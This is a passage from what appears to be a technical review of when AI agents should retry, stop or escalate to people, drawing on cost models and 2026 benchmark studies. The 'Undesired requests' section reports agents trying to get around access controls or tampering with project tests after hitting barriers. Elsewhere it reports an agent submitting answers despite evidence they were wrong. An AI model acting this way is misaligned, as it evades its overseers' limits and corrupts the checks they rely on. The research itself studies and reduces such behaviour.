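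Rough estimates are good enough when attempts are this cheap. If *p* is really 20% but the agent assumes 55%, it makes four attempts instead of three, which adds about $0.10 to the average cost of a fault. An error in *a*, the chance that an attempt on a recoverable fault works, can matter more. If *a* is only 20%, the agent should make up to 13 attempts before asking.

A developer could estimate p and a from logs. If retries eventually fixed 550 of 1,000 similar faults and the first retry fixed 385, then p is about 0.55 and a is about 385/550, or 0.7. But if the agents in the logs stopped retrying too soon, some recoverable faults will look permanent, and the estimate of p will be too low.

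The cost of help should include the cost of any delay. In Wang and colleagues' model, a person who is available with probability A in each period takes 1/A periods to respond on average. If a delay costs $5 an hour and the manager has a one-in-four chance of being available each hour, the expected four-hour wait adds $20. This raises the cost of help from $15 to $35, so the agent should make five attempts instead of four before asking.

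### When another policy wins

Retrying before asking isn't always the cheapest policy. The table changes one invented figure at a time.

| Situation | Four attempts, then carry on alone | Ask at once | Four attempts, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $34.15 | $15.00 | **$7.33** |
| An unresolved fault costs $10 | **$5.06** | $15.00 | $7.33 |
| Each attempt has a 5% chance of a $200 duplicate order | $59.94 | **$15.00** | $33.13 |

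If an unresolved fault costs less than the $15 that human help costs, the agent should carry on alone after its retries fail. A missing product photo in a quote comparison might be one such fault. If an unresolved fault costs between $15 and about $32, retrying and then asking is cheapest, although carrying on alone is still cheaper than asking at once.

Asking at once is better when retries are dangerous. A 5% chance of a $200 duplicate adds $10 to the average cost of each attempt, bringing it to $10.20. The first attempt saves only $5.78 on average, so the agent shouldn't make it. Making one attempt and then asking for help would cost about $19.43. The agent should make two attempts if the chance of a duplicate is 1%, and none if it is above about 2.8%. Li found a 56% duplicate rate for requests still in progress, which is far above this limit.

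The risk also depends on the model and on how the tool describes its options. Liu and colleagues gave models a valid idempotency key and an extra key that the models should not have used. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". The related models Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. Developers should therefore measure the duplicate rate with the model and tool descriptions they plan to use.

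Liu and colleagues use a stricter standard than expected cost. They consider a retry justified only if a key makes it safe or there is proof that the first request never ran. The expected-cost rule would accept a 1% risk of a $200 duplicate. For a €6,000 payment, the two standards almost always lead to the same decision, since even a 1% risk of a duplicate adds €60 to the expected cost of a retry.

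### When the person may be wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the person always resolves the fault. Suppose instead that they succeed 80% of the time and that the fault otherwise remains unresolved. Asking then costs $15 + 0.2 × $74 = $29.80, so the agent should make five attempts before asking, although the fifth saves very little. The average cost of a fault rises from $7.33 to $14.06, which is still less than the cost of asking at once or carrying on alone. After the retries have failed, asking is better than carrying on alone as long as the person resolves more than 15/74, or about 20%, of the remaining faults.

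The person's overall success rate can overstate how often they will fix the faults that reach them, because retries remove the easy ones. After four failures, 99% of the remaining faults are ones that retrying can't fix. Suppose a person resolves 95% of recoverable faults but only 70% of the others, for an overall rate of about 84%. A calculation based on the overall rate would put the cost of four attempts followed by asking at $12.80 per fault, but the true cost is $17.34.

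A wrong answer, such as a mistaken instruction to pay again, can also do more damage than no answer. If a wrong answer costs $200 instead of $74, asking is better than carrying on alone only if the person is right more than 70.5% of the time.

The rule for acting on a decision changes too. If the person is right with probability h, asking costs H + (1 − h) × E, and the agent should act when

r ≥ h − H/E

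If asking a person costs $15 and an error costs $200, asking is worthwhile when the agent's chance of being right is below 92.5%, assuming the person is always right. If the person is right only 90% of the time, that threshold falls to 82.5%.

### Estimating the chance of success during the work

An agent's chance of success can change while it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes that a small model keep estimating how likely its answer is to be right and hand the question to a larger model if the estimate falls too low. Shaikh calls this "self-escalation", but no person takes part.

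The small model starts with its usual success rate as its estimated chance of success, then updates that estimate after each token using signals such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. A signal that is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones halves the odds of success, so a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1, would fall to 43%.

#### The threshold

Suppose the small model has written t of T tokens. Each further token costs κ, a switch costs γ, a wrong answer costs E, and the larger model is right with probability h. Switching now costs γ + (1 − h) × E. Finishing alone costs (T − t) × κ + (1 − r) × E. The small model should therefore switch if its estimate r is below

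h − γ/E + (T − t) × κ/E

The first two terms are the same as those in the threshold for a fallible person, except that the larger model replaces the person. The last term is the cost of finishing the answer, so the threshold is highest at the start.

This comparison ignores the option of writing a little more and switching later. Waiting can help because further tokens may provide evidence of whether the answer is going well. Shaikh calculates the best policy, called optimal stopping, by working backwards from the last token and including the value of this evidence. Retrying a failed call doesn't require the same calculation because a successful attempt ends the problem and a failed one can only lower the agent's estimate.

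#### The simulation

Shaikh tested the policies on 40,000 simulated questions with answers of 40 tokens. The small model was right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The penalties were 1 for a wrong answer, 0.002 for each token and 0.15 for a switch.

| Policy | Correct answers | Average cost, excluding errors | Questions switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
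| Larger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Switch at the simple threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The simple threshold started at 82.8%, well above the small model's usual success rate, so the agent switched after one token on 62% of questions. With optimal stopping, the threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the answer and rose to 75% at the last token, when no more evidence could come in.

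Shaikh acknowledges that optimal stopping beating the larger model alone is an artefact of the simulation. The larger model there is right 90% of the time, however hard the question is. The small model can therefore keep the questions it is almost sure to get right and pass the rest to the larger model without lowering that model's success rate.

#### Why calibration matters

Shaikh proves that, at the simple threshold, miscalibration increases the loss per decision by at most E times the average error in the agent's estimates, where E is the loss from a wrong answer. If the estimates are off by 0.1 on average, the added loss is at most 10% of E.

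The most harmful errors occur when the model is confidently wrong. When Shaikh gave 30% of wrong answers the same signals as right ones in a simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions passed on also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the model kept some that it should have passed on.

A model that estimates a 60% chance of being right on every question is calibrated on average if it gets 60% of them right, but those estimates can't help it decide which questions to pass on. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which also penalises estimates that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

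Shaikh concludes that improving calibration matters more than improving the decision rule. The simulation supports the importance of calibration, but the rule matters too, because the simple threshold did worse than optimal stopping even though both used the same estimates.

#### The test on real models

Shaikh then tested the idea on 257 short programming problems with automatic tests, using Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the problems and the larger one 80.9%. A logistic regression estimated the smaller model's chance of success from the average of its signals so far. The regression's AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer, hardly better than guessing, to 0.76 at the end. An agent that switches early saves tokens but relies on weaker evidence.

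When the smaller model switched as soon as its estimate fell below 50%, it handed 37% of the problems to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Together, the models solved 74.7% of the problems and generated about as many tokens as the smaller model alone. When the smaller model finished every answer before deciding whether to switch, reaching 75% took 41% more tokens than the smaller model used alone. These counts treat all tokens alike, although a token from the larger model costs more to produce.

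The experiment was a single run with one pair of models. It used a fixed threshold, so it didn't test optimal stopping. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The signals may be less useful for tool failures, since a model's uncertainty about its own text is probably a weak predictor of whether a supplier's server will recover.

The larger model solved 54 of the 97 problems that the smaller one had failed (55.7%), compared with 80.9% of all problems. In the threshold, h should therefore be the helper's success rate on the cases that the agent hands over. The same applies to a person, who may succeed far more often on routine questions than on faults that the agent has already failed to fix.

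## Do agents ask for help at the right time?

Coding agents stuck on a fault that only outside help can fix usually stop much sooner when they have a tool for calling a person, although a few also give up on faults that would have cleared on their own. This finding comes from one of the three main studies on the question, all from 2026. In all three, either a program answered requests in place of a person or the test ended when the agent asked for help, so the studies can't show how much human time the requests would take.

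### Faults that only a person can fix

*Knowing When to Stop* introduces ImpasseBench, the closest yet to a direct comparison between agents that can call a person and agents that can't. In each of its 102 tasks, an agent must fix a bug in one of ten Python projects. The researchers planted twelve problems in these tasks, one at a time.

| Kind of problem | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
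| Persistent barrier | 6 | The agent can't write to the folder that contains the bug | Try the permitted repairs, then report that it needs help |
| Blocked testing | 3 | The agent can edit the code but can't read the tests | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The work environment rejects two calls, then works again | Retry and continue |
| Nothing to repair | 1 | The code no longer contains the reported bug | Check, then report this |

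Eight models attempted the tasks both with and without the tool for calling a person, in 19,371 runs total. Agents without the tool could still stop honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified. Each run had a limit of 80 steps, which was rarely too few. When a run had no planted problem or only a temporary fault, agents finished within the limit 98.5% of the time.

#### When the evidence is sufficient

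The researchers judged each agent by what it did after it had enough evidence to identify the problem. For each problem, they wrote a card, which the agent never saw, listing this evidence. A program compares every tool call and result with the card. For faults in the environment, the evidence becomes sufficient at step t\*, the first step by which the record contains all of the following:

- k failed calls in a row of the expected kind
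- a result that reveals the cause
- for a missing software package, a failed attempt to install or download it

For the write-protected folder, k is 1. One refused edit is enough once the agent has also seen that another account owns the files, or has tried and failed to change the permissions. When the work environment stops responding, k is 3, because the temporary version of this fault lasts exactly two calls.

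The agents made far more than a few extra attempts after t\*. Some of these may have been reasonable attempts at self-recovery, since agents fix many of their errors without help. The agents also couldn't know about the two-call limit, and a real outage might clear after five calls or fifty.

#### How long agents carried on

In runs with a persistent barrier and no tool for calling a person, agents had sufficient evidence in 98.6% of cases, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls. Only a fifth of the runs ended within ten steps of t\*, and 33.5% used all 80 steps. Agents had sufficient evidence in every run that used all 80.

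This rules out the simplest explanation for over-persistence, that the agents had not yet found out what was wrong. But the program checks only whether the evidence appears in the record, not whether the models understood it.

When the work environment permanently stopped responding, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made more than 70 further calls. About 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's. A loop detector that looks for identical calls would catch Kimi but miss Haiku.

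### What changes when agents can call a person

The tool files a ticket and ends the run. It came with an instruction to hand over persistent problems with the environment, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from the instruction's.

The researchers compared 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent had sufficient evidence both with and without the tool. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Agents took just as long to collect the evidence, but their average number of calls afterwards fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The table shows the results for persistent barriers by model.

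| Model | Ordinary tasks solved | Used all 80 steps, without → with tool | Calls after t\*, without → with tool | Asked for help when it could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 0% → 0% | 11 → 4 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 0% → 0% | 10 → 2 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 40.5% → 0.5% | 56 → 14 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 48.8% → 12.2% | 60 → 29 | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 90.4% → 25.8% | 66 → 36 | 69% |
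| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 87.1% → 13.8% | 68 → 23 | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 22 → 18 | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 0.6% → 0% | 15 → 14 | 20% |

A model's skill at repairing code doesn't reliably predict when it will stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many ordinary tasks as GPT-5.6 Terra, but without the tool it used up its steps in 40.5% of runs, while Terra never did. The two Qwen models were the weakest at programming but almost never ran out of steps, because they tended to submit their work marked as unverified.

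Agents with the tool did not always use it promptly. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had sufficient evidence at step 12 but made 30 more calls before asking for help at step 43. Across all models, fewer than half of the runs with the tool ended within ten steps of t\*.

The tool also made no clear difference to how agents handled some problems. When a software package was missing and the agent could not install it, agents filed only two tickets in 264 runs. They usually carried on with the repair, and some tested it with a substitute for the package. When the reported bug was already gone, agents gave the right response in about 11% of runs with or without the tool. They didn't need a person's help in these runs, but they had difficulty accepting that there was nothing to repair.

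#### Undesired requests

Some agents tried to bypass a barrier, for instance by getting around access controls or tampering with the project's tests. The researchers counted these attempts even when the system refused the request. All of them came after the agent had sufficient evidence. In one run, the first came at step 69.

The tool reduced the share of runs with an undesired request after t\* from 3.89% (166 runs) to 0.68% (29 runs). More than half of the 166 runs came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made an undesired request in 18% of its runs without the tool. The Qwen models made no undesired requests.

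An agent that stops earlier has less time to make undesired requests. These requests fell by more than four fifths, while calls after t\* fell by about half, so shorter runs may not explain the whole reduction. But if agents make undesired requests mainly late in a run, after permitted methods have failed, stopping earlier would prevent most of them.

### Premature handoffs

The tool caused a few agents to stop too soon. In one of the temporary faults, the work environment rejected two calls and then worked normally. Agents with the tool asked for help in 10 of 816 runs with this fault, and all ten repairs failed because the agents had not changed any code. Nine of these runs used GPT-5.6 Terra. Its success rate on the two temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though this difference could be due to chance.

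Terra's premature handoffs came after file editor failures. It asked for help in 9 of the 15 runs where the editor failed first, but in none of the 87 where the command line failed first. For Terra and Kimi combined, the editor failed first in 24 runs. The agents continued in 14 of these and produced a repair every time, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. In ten of the 14 runs, the agent changed the files from the command line and never returned to the editor, which amounts to using a substitute tool.

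The benchmark exaggerates the harm of each premature handoff, because a real person could tell the agent to try again. But it may understate how many requests would be premature, since persistent barriers outnumber temporary faults in its runs. Terra asked for help in 4.4% of its runs with a temporary fault and 93.7% of those with a persistent barrier. At those rates, if a workplace had 20 temporary faults for every persistent barrier, almost half of Terra's requests would be premature.

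One remedy is to have the harness retry before the model has to decide anything. The researchers tested this in a follow-up with Qwen3-Coder 30B. After a connection error, the harness made up to two more attempts, but it never repeated an edit. It ran a harmless command to check whether the environment was working again. The temporary fault cleared in all 102 runs, but the model had also recovered every time without automatic retries, so they could not improve its recovery rate. Terra might have benefited more.

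Permission to stop can have a cruder effect on small models. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents answered questions by querying sources that sometimes kept failing. When researchers told Qwen3-8B that it could answer without evidence, it stopped earlier but took little account of what it had found. On questions where the source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before receiving any real result 55% of the time. These agents stopped by giving an answer, so the experiment didn't directly test when agents call a person. But it suggests that agents with permission to stop also need clear guidance on when to do so.

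### A monitor for agents that rarely ask

Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only a fifth of the runs where it needed to, so *Knowing When to Stop* also tested an external monitor. This set of rules in the harness looks for combinations of results that suggest the agent may need help, such as a refused edit, evidence that another account owns the file, and a refused attempt to change its permissions. When it finds one, it adds to the agent's record a partly completed ticket and a reminder to review what work is still possible, but the agent still decides what to do.

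The test used 102 new tasks and five persistent barriers. In every run, the agent had the tool for calling a person, and in half of the runs, the monitor sent reminders. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued with the remaining steps. The table gives the number of runs out of 102 for each barrier.

| Barrier | Asked for help, without → with monitor | Solved the task, without → with monitor |
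|---|---|---|
| Disk is read-only | 2 → 14 | 0 → 7 |
| Disk is full | 3 → 14 | 1 → 9 |
| Agent can't write to the source files | 4 → 79 | 2 → 43 |
| Agent can't read the source files | 12 → 51 | 4 → 26 |
| Work environment stops responding | 62 → 59 | 32 → 26 |
| All five | 83 → 217 | 39 → 111 |

Overall, success rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The gain came almost entirely from more requests for help rather than better ones. Once the script had removed the barrier, the agent solved 47% of the tasks without the monitor and 51% with it, about the same as its success rate on tasks with no barrier.

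More than half of the extra successes came from one barrier, the write-protected source files. The monitor sends no reminders when the environment stops responding, because repeated connection errors don't show whether an outage will last. The small decline in that row is therefore probably due to chance.

A script that repairs the environment immediately and correctly is a best case, since a manager might take hours, refuse the request or fix the wrong thing. The tasks in the test were new, but the researchers had written the monitor's rules with these barriers in mind, and an unfamiliar fault would probably not match any of the rules. Even with the monitor, the agent failed to ask in more than half of the runs.

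The researchers also wanted to show that the monitor does no harm on tasks without a barrier. On 149 such tasks, the agent solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The monitor sent no reminders in these runs, so it is unlikely to have caused the difference. But the result did not meet the standard they had set in advance for ruling out a loss of more than three percentage points.

### What the tickets leave out

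An agent can ask for help at the right time but give the person too little information. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from runs with a persistent barrier. They showed it each task and ticket, but not which model had written the ticket.

It rated 74.1% of the tickets as giving the recipient enough information to start work. The other 25.9% needed clarification, and none were useless. Almost every ticket fully described the fault, the help the agent requested and the condition under which work could resume. But 35.7% gave only a partial account of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had made, what remained and whether it had tested anything. Nearly all the tickets that needed clarification had this problem.

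Models that frequently ask for help don't necessarily write good tickets. Kimi K2.5 asked for help in 82% of runs, but only 53% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked in 20% of runs, and 87% of its tickets were sufficient.

These ratings are provisional, because nobody has compared them with the judgement of people who would act on the tickets. Terra's own tickets received the highest rating, 92%, and a model may rate text in its own style higher even when the author isn't identified. The ratings also measure only how complete a ticket is, so a ticket that fully describes tests the agent never ran would still count as sufficient.

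### Asking for missing information

Sometimes an agent needs a person even though every tool works, because its instructions leave something out. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such gaps. The researchers put three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half in programming and half in writing database queries. A gap can be a missing detail, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. In one task, the agent has to find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick a stop has to be.

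Agents discover most gaps only as they work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions that resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. Agents required to ask all their questions at the start would therefore miss most of what they need to know.

#### The simulated person

The language model Llama-3.3-70B simulates the person who answers the agent's questions. It compares the agent's question with a stored list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". When Trinh and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

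This helper makes results easy to reproduce, but unlike a manager, it replies at once to any number of questions, and its stored answers are always correct. It is also less flexible, since a manager can ask what the agent means by a vague question.

#### The Ask-F1 score

Ask-F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve:

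Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an order for office chairs leaves out four details, and the purchasing agent asks five questions. Three of the questions each obtain a different missing detail, and the other two are irrelevant. Precision is 3/5, or 60%, and recall is 3/4, or 75%. Ask-F1 is therefore 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or 67%.

The score stays low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. In Trinh and colleagues' example, an agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

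Unlike the threshold formula for when to act alone, Ask-F1 does not factor in the burden of a question or the harm from a mistake. A missed detail counts the same whether it leads to the wrong shade of grey or a €6,000 loss.

#### The main results

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts. In the first case, the agent received all the missing information at the start. In the second, it had to ask for it.

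| Model | Database tasks, told → must ask | Programming tasks, told → must ask | Ask-F1, database / programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 22% / 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 32% / 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 45% / 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 58% / 30% |

The fall is steep partly because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have a 36% chance of resolving all four at least once, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on the database tasks. An agent that is moderately good at asking for help can therefore appear to fail almost completely on tasks with several gaps.

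The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per database task on average, although these tasks had about four gaps each. Gemini asked 6.6, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude asked 4.5 and did best on the database tasks, but its precision fell from 54% to 26% on the programming tasks.

Trinh and colleagues also found that agents did not always ask about a problem they had noticed. They used a language model to classify failures on the database tasks, and it attributed 20 of Claude's failures to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, even though Claude could ask for help. In eight of these, Claude submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Similarly, agents in ImpasseBench had the evidence but didn't act on it. Claude's 20 cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

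#### Newer models

These results are already out of date for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.7 once ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, solving 27.7% of all tasks within three attempts. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%.

The newer models must be much better at asking. Better programming alone can't explain the improvement, because agents almost never solve these tasks without resolving the gaps, and earlier models could already solve most of them with full information. However, 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so developers could have trained their models on similar ones. Given this improvement, the newest models might also not carry on as long in ImpasseBench as the eight models the researchers tested.

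#### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench* that training raised a model's Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, and that the model solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved its asking on the other, though by less, which suggests it learned something more general than which database details are often missing.

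The test used only 30 tasks of each kind, and the same simulated person answered the questions in both training and testing. The reward also includes only a small penalty for irrelevant questions. A question with probability p of targeting a gap earns 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, which is positive if p is above 25%. Even without the bonus at the end, asking increases the model's average reward when almost three in four of its questions are irrelevant. A developer whose users are busy would need a larger penalty.

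### How sure a model must be before it acts

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how sure eight models had to be before they acted alone. Each model made simple predictions about recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. It then chose whether to act on each prediction or pass the decision to a person.

The study tests single decisions with two possible answers. The model has no tools and no record of failed attempts, and a mistake does not affect any later step. The study is therefore weaker evidence than ImpasseBench about long tasks, but it isolates the choice between acting and asking for help.

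#### Thresholds

For each case, the researchers told the model how reliable the prediction was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of similar applications. They then calculated the reliability at which the model would ask a person half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. They had not told the models how bad a mistake or a request for help would be. The last column, calculated with the formula r = 1 − H/E, shows how many times worse than a request for help a mistake would have to be to justify each threshold.

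| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times the cost of asking |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the line the researchers fitted to the results, the model would ask for help more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicts its threshold. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same family, but their thresholds differ by 38 percentage points. If a company replaced one with the other and changed nothing else, its staff could get far more or far fewer requests for help.

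#### Overconfidence

The researchers then removed the reliability figure to find out how accurate each model assumed itself to be. For example, if a model asked for help in 30% of cases both without the figure and when the figure was 85%, they inferred that it acted as if it were 85% accurate.

By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Their estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close to its actual accuracy, at 80% compared with 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low for some loan decisions and 27 points too high for some decisions about toxic comments.

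The method is indirect and works best if a model always asks for help less often as the reliability figure rises. Some models did not follow this pattern, so the estimates for them are less certain.

#### Stating costs and allowing reasoning

In another test, the researchers told two models that a wrong answer would be penalized four times as heavily as asking for help, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also varied whether the models could reason at length first. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between answering and asking.

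| Conditions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much by itself. When it reasoned without knowing the costs, its predictions improved, but it asked for help less often. Even with both changes, the models made the wrong choice in 21% and 13% of cases, although the rule requires only one comparison with a known number. The tests with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition, so small differences between them mean little.

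#### Fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples that each showed how to read the reliability figure, work out the expected cost of a mistake and compare it with the cost of asking. The fine-tuned model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including for film recommendations, which were not in its training examples.

This near-perfect result depends on the reliability figure. When the researchers removed it, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of right choices fell to about 84%. That average overstates the model's ability because it includes cases where a mistake is treated as 20 or 50 times as bad as asking, and almost any estimate leads to the same choice. When a mistake was treated as four times as bad as asking, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply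 the rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

After a tool failure, an agent rarely receives such a figure. The harness could supply one from past logs, for example by adding to the error message that, after two failed attempts, further retries have fixed 7% of similar faults. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not test tool failures, but their results suggest that a model with this training could use the figure well. The model would still need an estimate of how bad a mistake would be.

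## What must pass between agent and person

A well-timed request for help can still fail if the recipient doesn't know enough to act safely. Suppose the purchasing agent stops after the payment timeout and writes to the finance department, "Payment failed for the chair order. Please complete it." An accountant who trusts this message may pay the supplier twice.

The accountant needs to know what the agent has done, what is uncertain, what nobody should do yet and what help the agent needs. Agents often leave part of this out, as they did in more than a third of the tickets in *Knowing When to Stop*.

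### What a usable report contains

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) suggests giving the person the original request, the full log, any partial results, the state of the task at the moment of failure and the reason for stopping. This list leaves out what the person should avoid doing next. The table adds that and a few other fields to a report on the chair payment, and shows a poor report beside it. The example assumes that the payment service doesn't support idempotency keys, so the agent can't safely retry by itself.

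| Field | Poor report | Usable report |
|---|---|---|
| Task and settled choices | Chair order | Buy 30 office chairs for €6,000 from the supplier the manager chose |
| Finished work | Almost done | Steps 1 to 11 are complete, including the stock reservation and the purchase order. Steps 13 to 20 haven't started |
| What is uncertain | Payment failed | The agent sent €6,000 at 2.02 p.m. and got no reply. The payment may have gone through, may still be in progress or may never have run |
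| Evidence | Tried to fix it | The agent sent one request, which timed out. The payment record was empty at 2.10 p.m., but a pending payment might not appear there |
| Forbidden action | (blank) | Don't pay the supplier by any method until the payment provider confirms that the first request can no longer go through. Only the finance department can lift this ban |
| Help needed | Please complete the payment | Ask the provider to trace the request and either confirm or cancel it |
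| Deadline and safe alternative | Urgent | The stock reservation expires at 5 p.m. The agent will extend it free of charge at 4.30 p.m. unless someone objects |
| When the agent can resume | (blank) | When someone sends proof of a single payment. The next step is to book the delivery |

The ban on paying matters most, because an accountant who sees an unpaid supplier will naturally want to pay. It has to cover every method of payment, including bank transfers. The times also matter, because a record that was empty at 2.10 p.m. is weak evidence by 4 p.m., and the accountant can check it again.

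Xu's prototype raised an agent's success rate from 75.8% to 83.6%, but this is almost no evidence about handoffs to people. Only three of the 517 runs involved a handoff, and one of those succeeded. The 517 runs took 0.06 seconds in total, so no person could have taken part.

### What a good record saves

Larger experiments have tested handoffs from one agent to another. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured the extra work a successor has to do when its predecessor leaves an incomplete record. The researchers started the model Qwen3.6-27B on 75 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted it at up to three points in each: after its first edit, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. This produced 181 interrupted tasks.

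Every successor received the original task and the files as the first agent had left them. Some received nothing else, while the rest also received either the full record of the first agent's work, a free-form summary or a structured note. Software fills in some fields of the structured note from the log, such as which files changed and how the last test ended. A model writes the rest, including the remaining uncertainty, any changes that may need undoing and the recommended next action.

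Three models took over each task once with each kind of record, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table shows the median number of events (model actions and tool results) and the share of tasks solved.

| Successor | Files only | Full record | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
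| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Successors did less work with every kind of record. The notes reduced the number of events by 20% to 46%, and the full record reduced it by 57% to 59%. Successors with a record also processed 42% to 63% fewer input tokens over the whole task, even though the full record made their first prompt about 12 times as long. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes.

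The effect on success was smaller. The full record raised the success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points, but the gains from notes were statistically clear only for Devstral. Records helped Devstral most when the first agent had just responded to a failed test. In these cases, the files contain the latest change but not the failed test that prompted it. Devstral solved 19% of these 31 tasks with the files alone and 39% with either the full record or the summary.

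Without a record, a successor may also undo finished work. In 61 of the 181 tasks, the files already contained a correct solution when the successor took over. Devstral broke 23% of these solutions when it had only the files, compared with 2% when it had a summary and 7% when it had a structured note.

On similar software problems, Ganz and colleagues found that the full record helped when the stronger model worked first but hurt when the weaker model went first. KC and Budathoki's results fit this pattern, because the first agent in their main experiment was probably at least as capable as its successors.

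For a person, the length of the record is probably a bigger problem. The full record added about 80,000 characters to the prompt, or roughly 13,000 words, which would take almost an hour to read. The notes added fewer than 500 words. A manager therefore needs a note, and access to the full record to check details.

But a short note can omit a detail the successor needs. In one task, the structured note left the test status unclear and the successor failed, while successors with the summary or the full record succeeded. In another task, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the bug and the relevant test. A report with fixed fields should therefore also have room for anything that doesn't fit them.

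### Finishing only the remaining work

A successor that knows what happened may still misjudge what remains to be done. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, give the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The user has confirmed which invoice to pay and the payment has gone through, but the agent hasn't sent the receipt. Starting again would pay the invoice twice, and stopping would leave the receipt unsent. A valid continuation σ must satisfy

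Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; F) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

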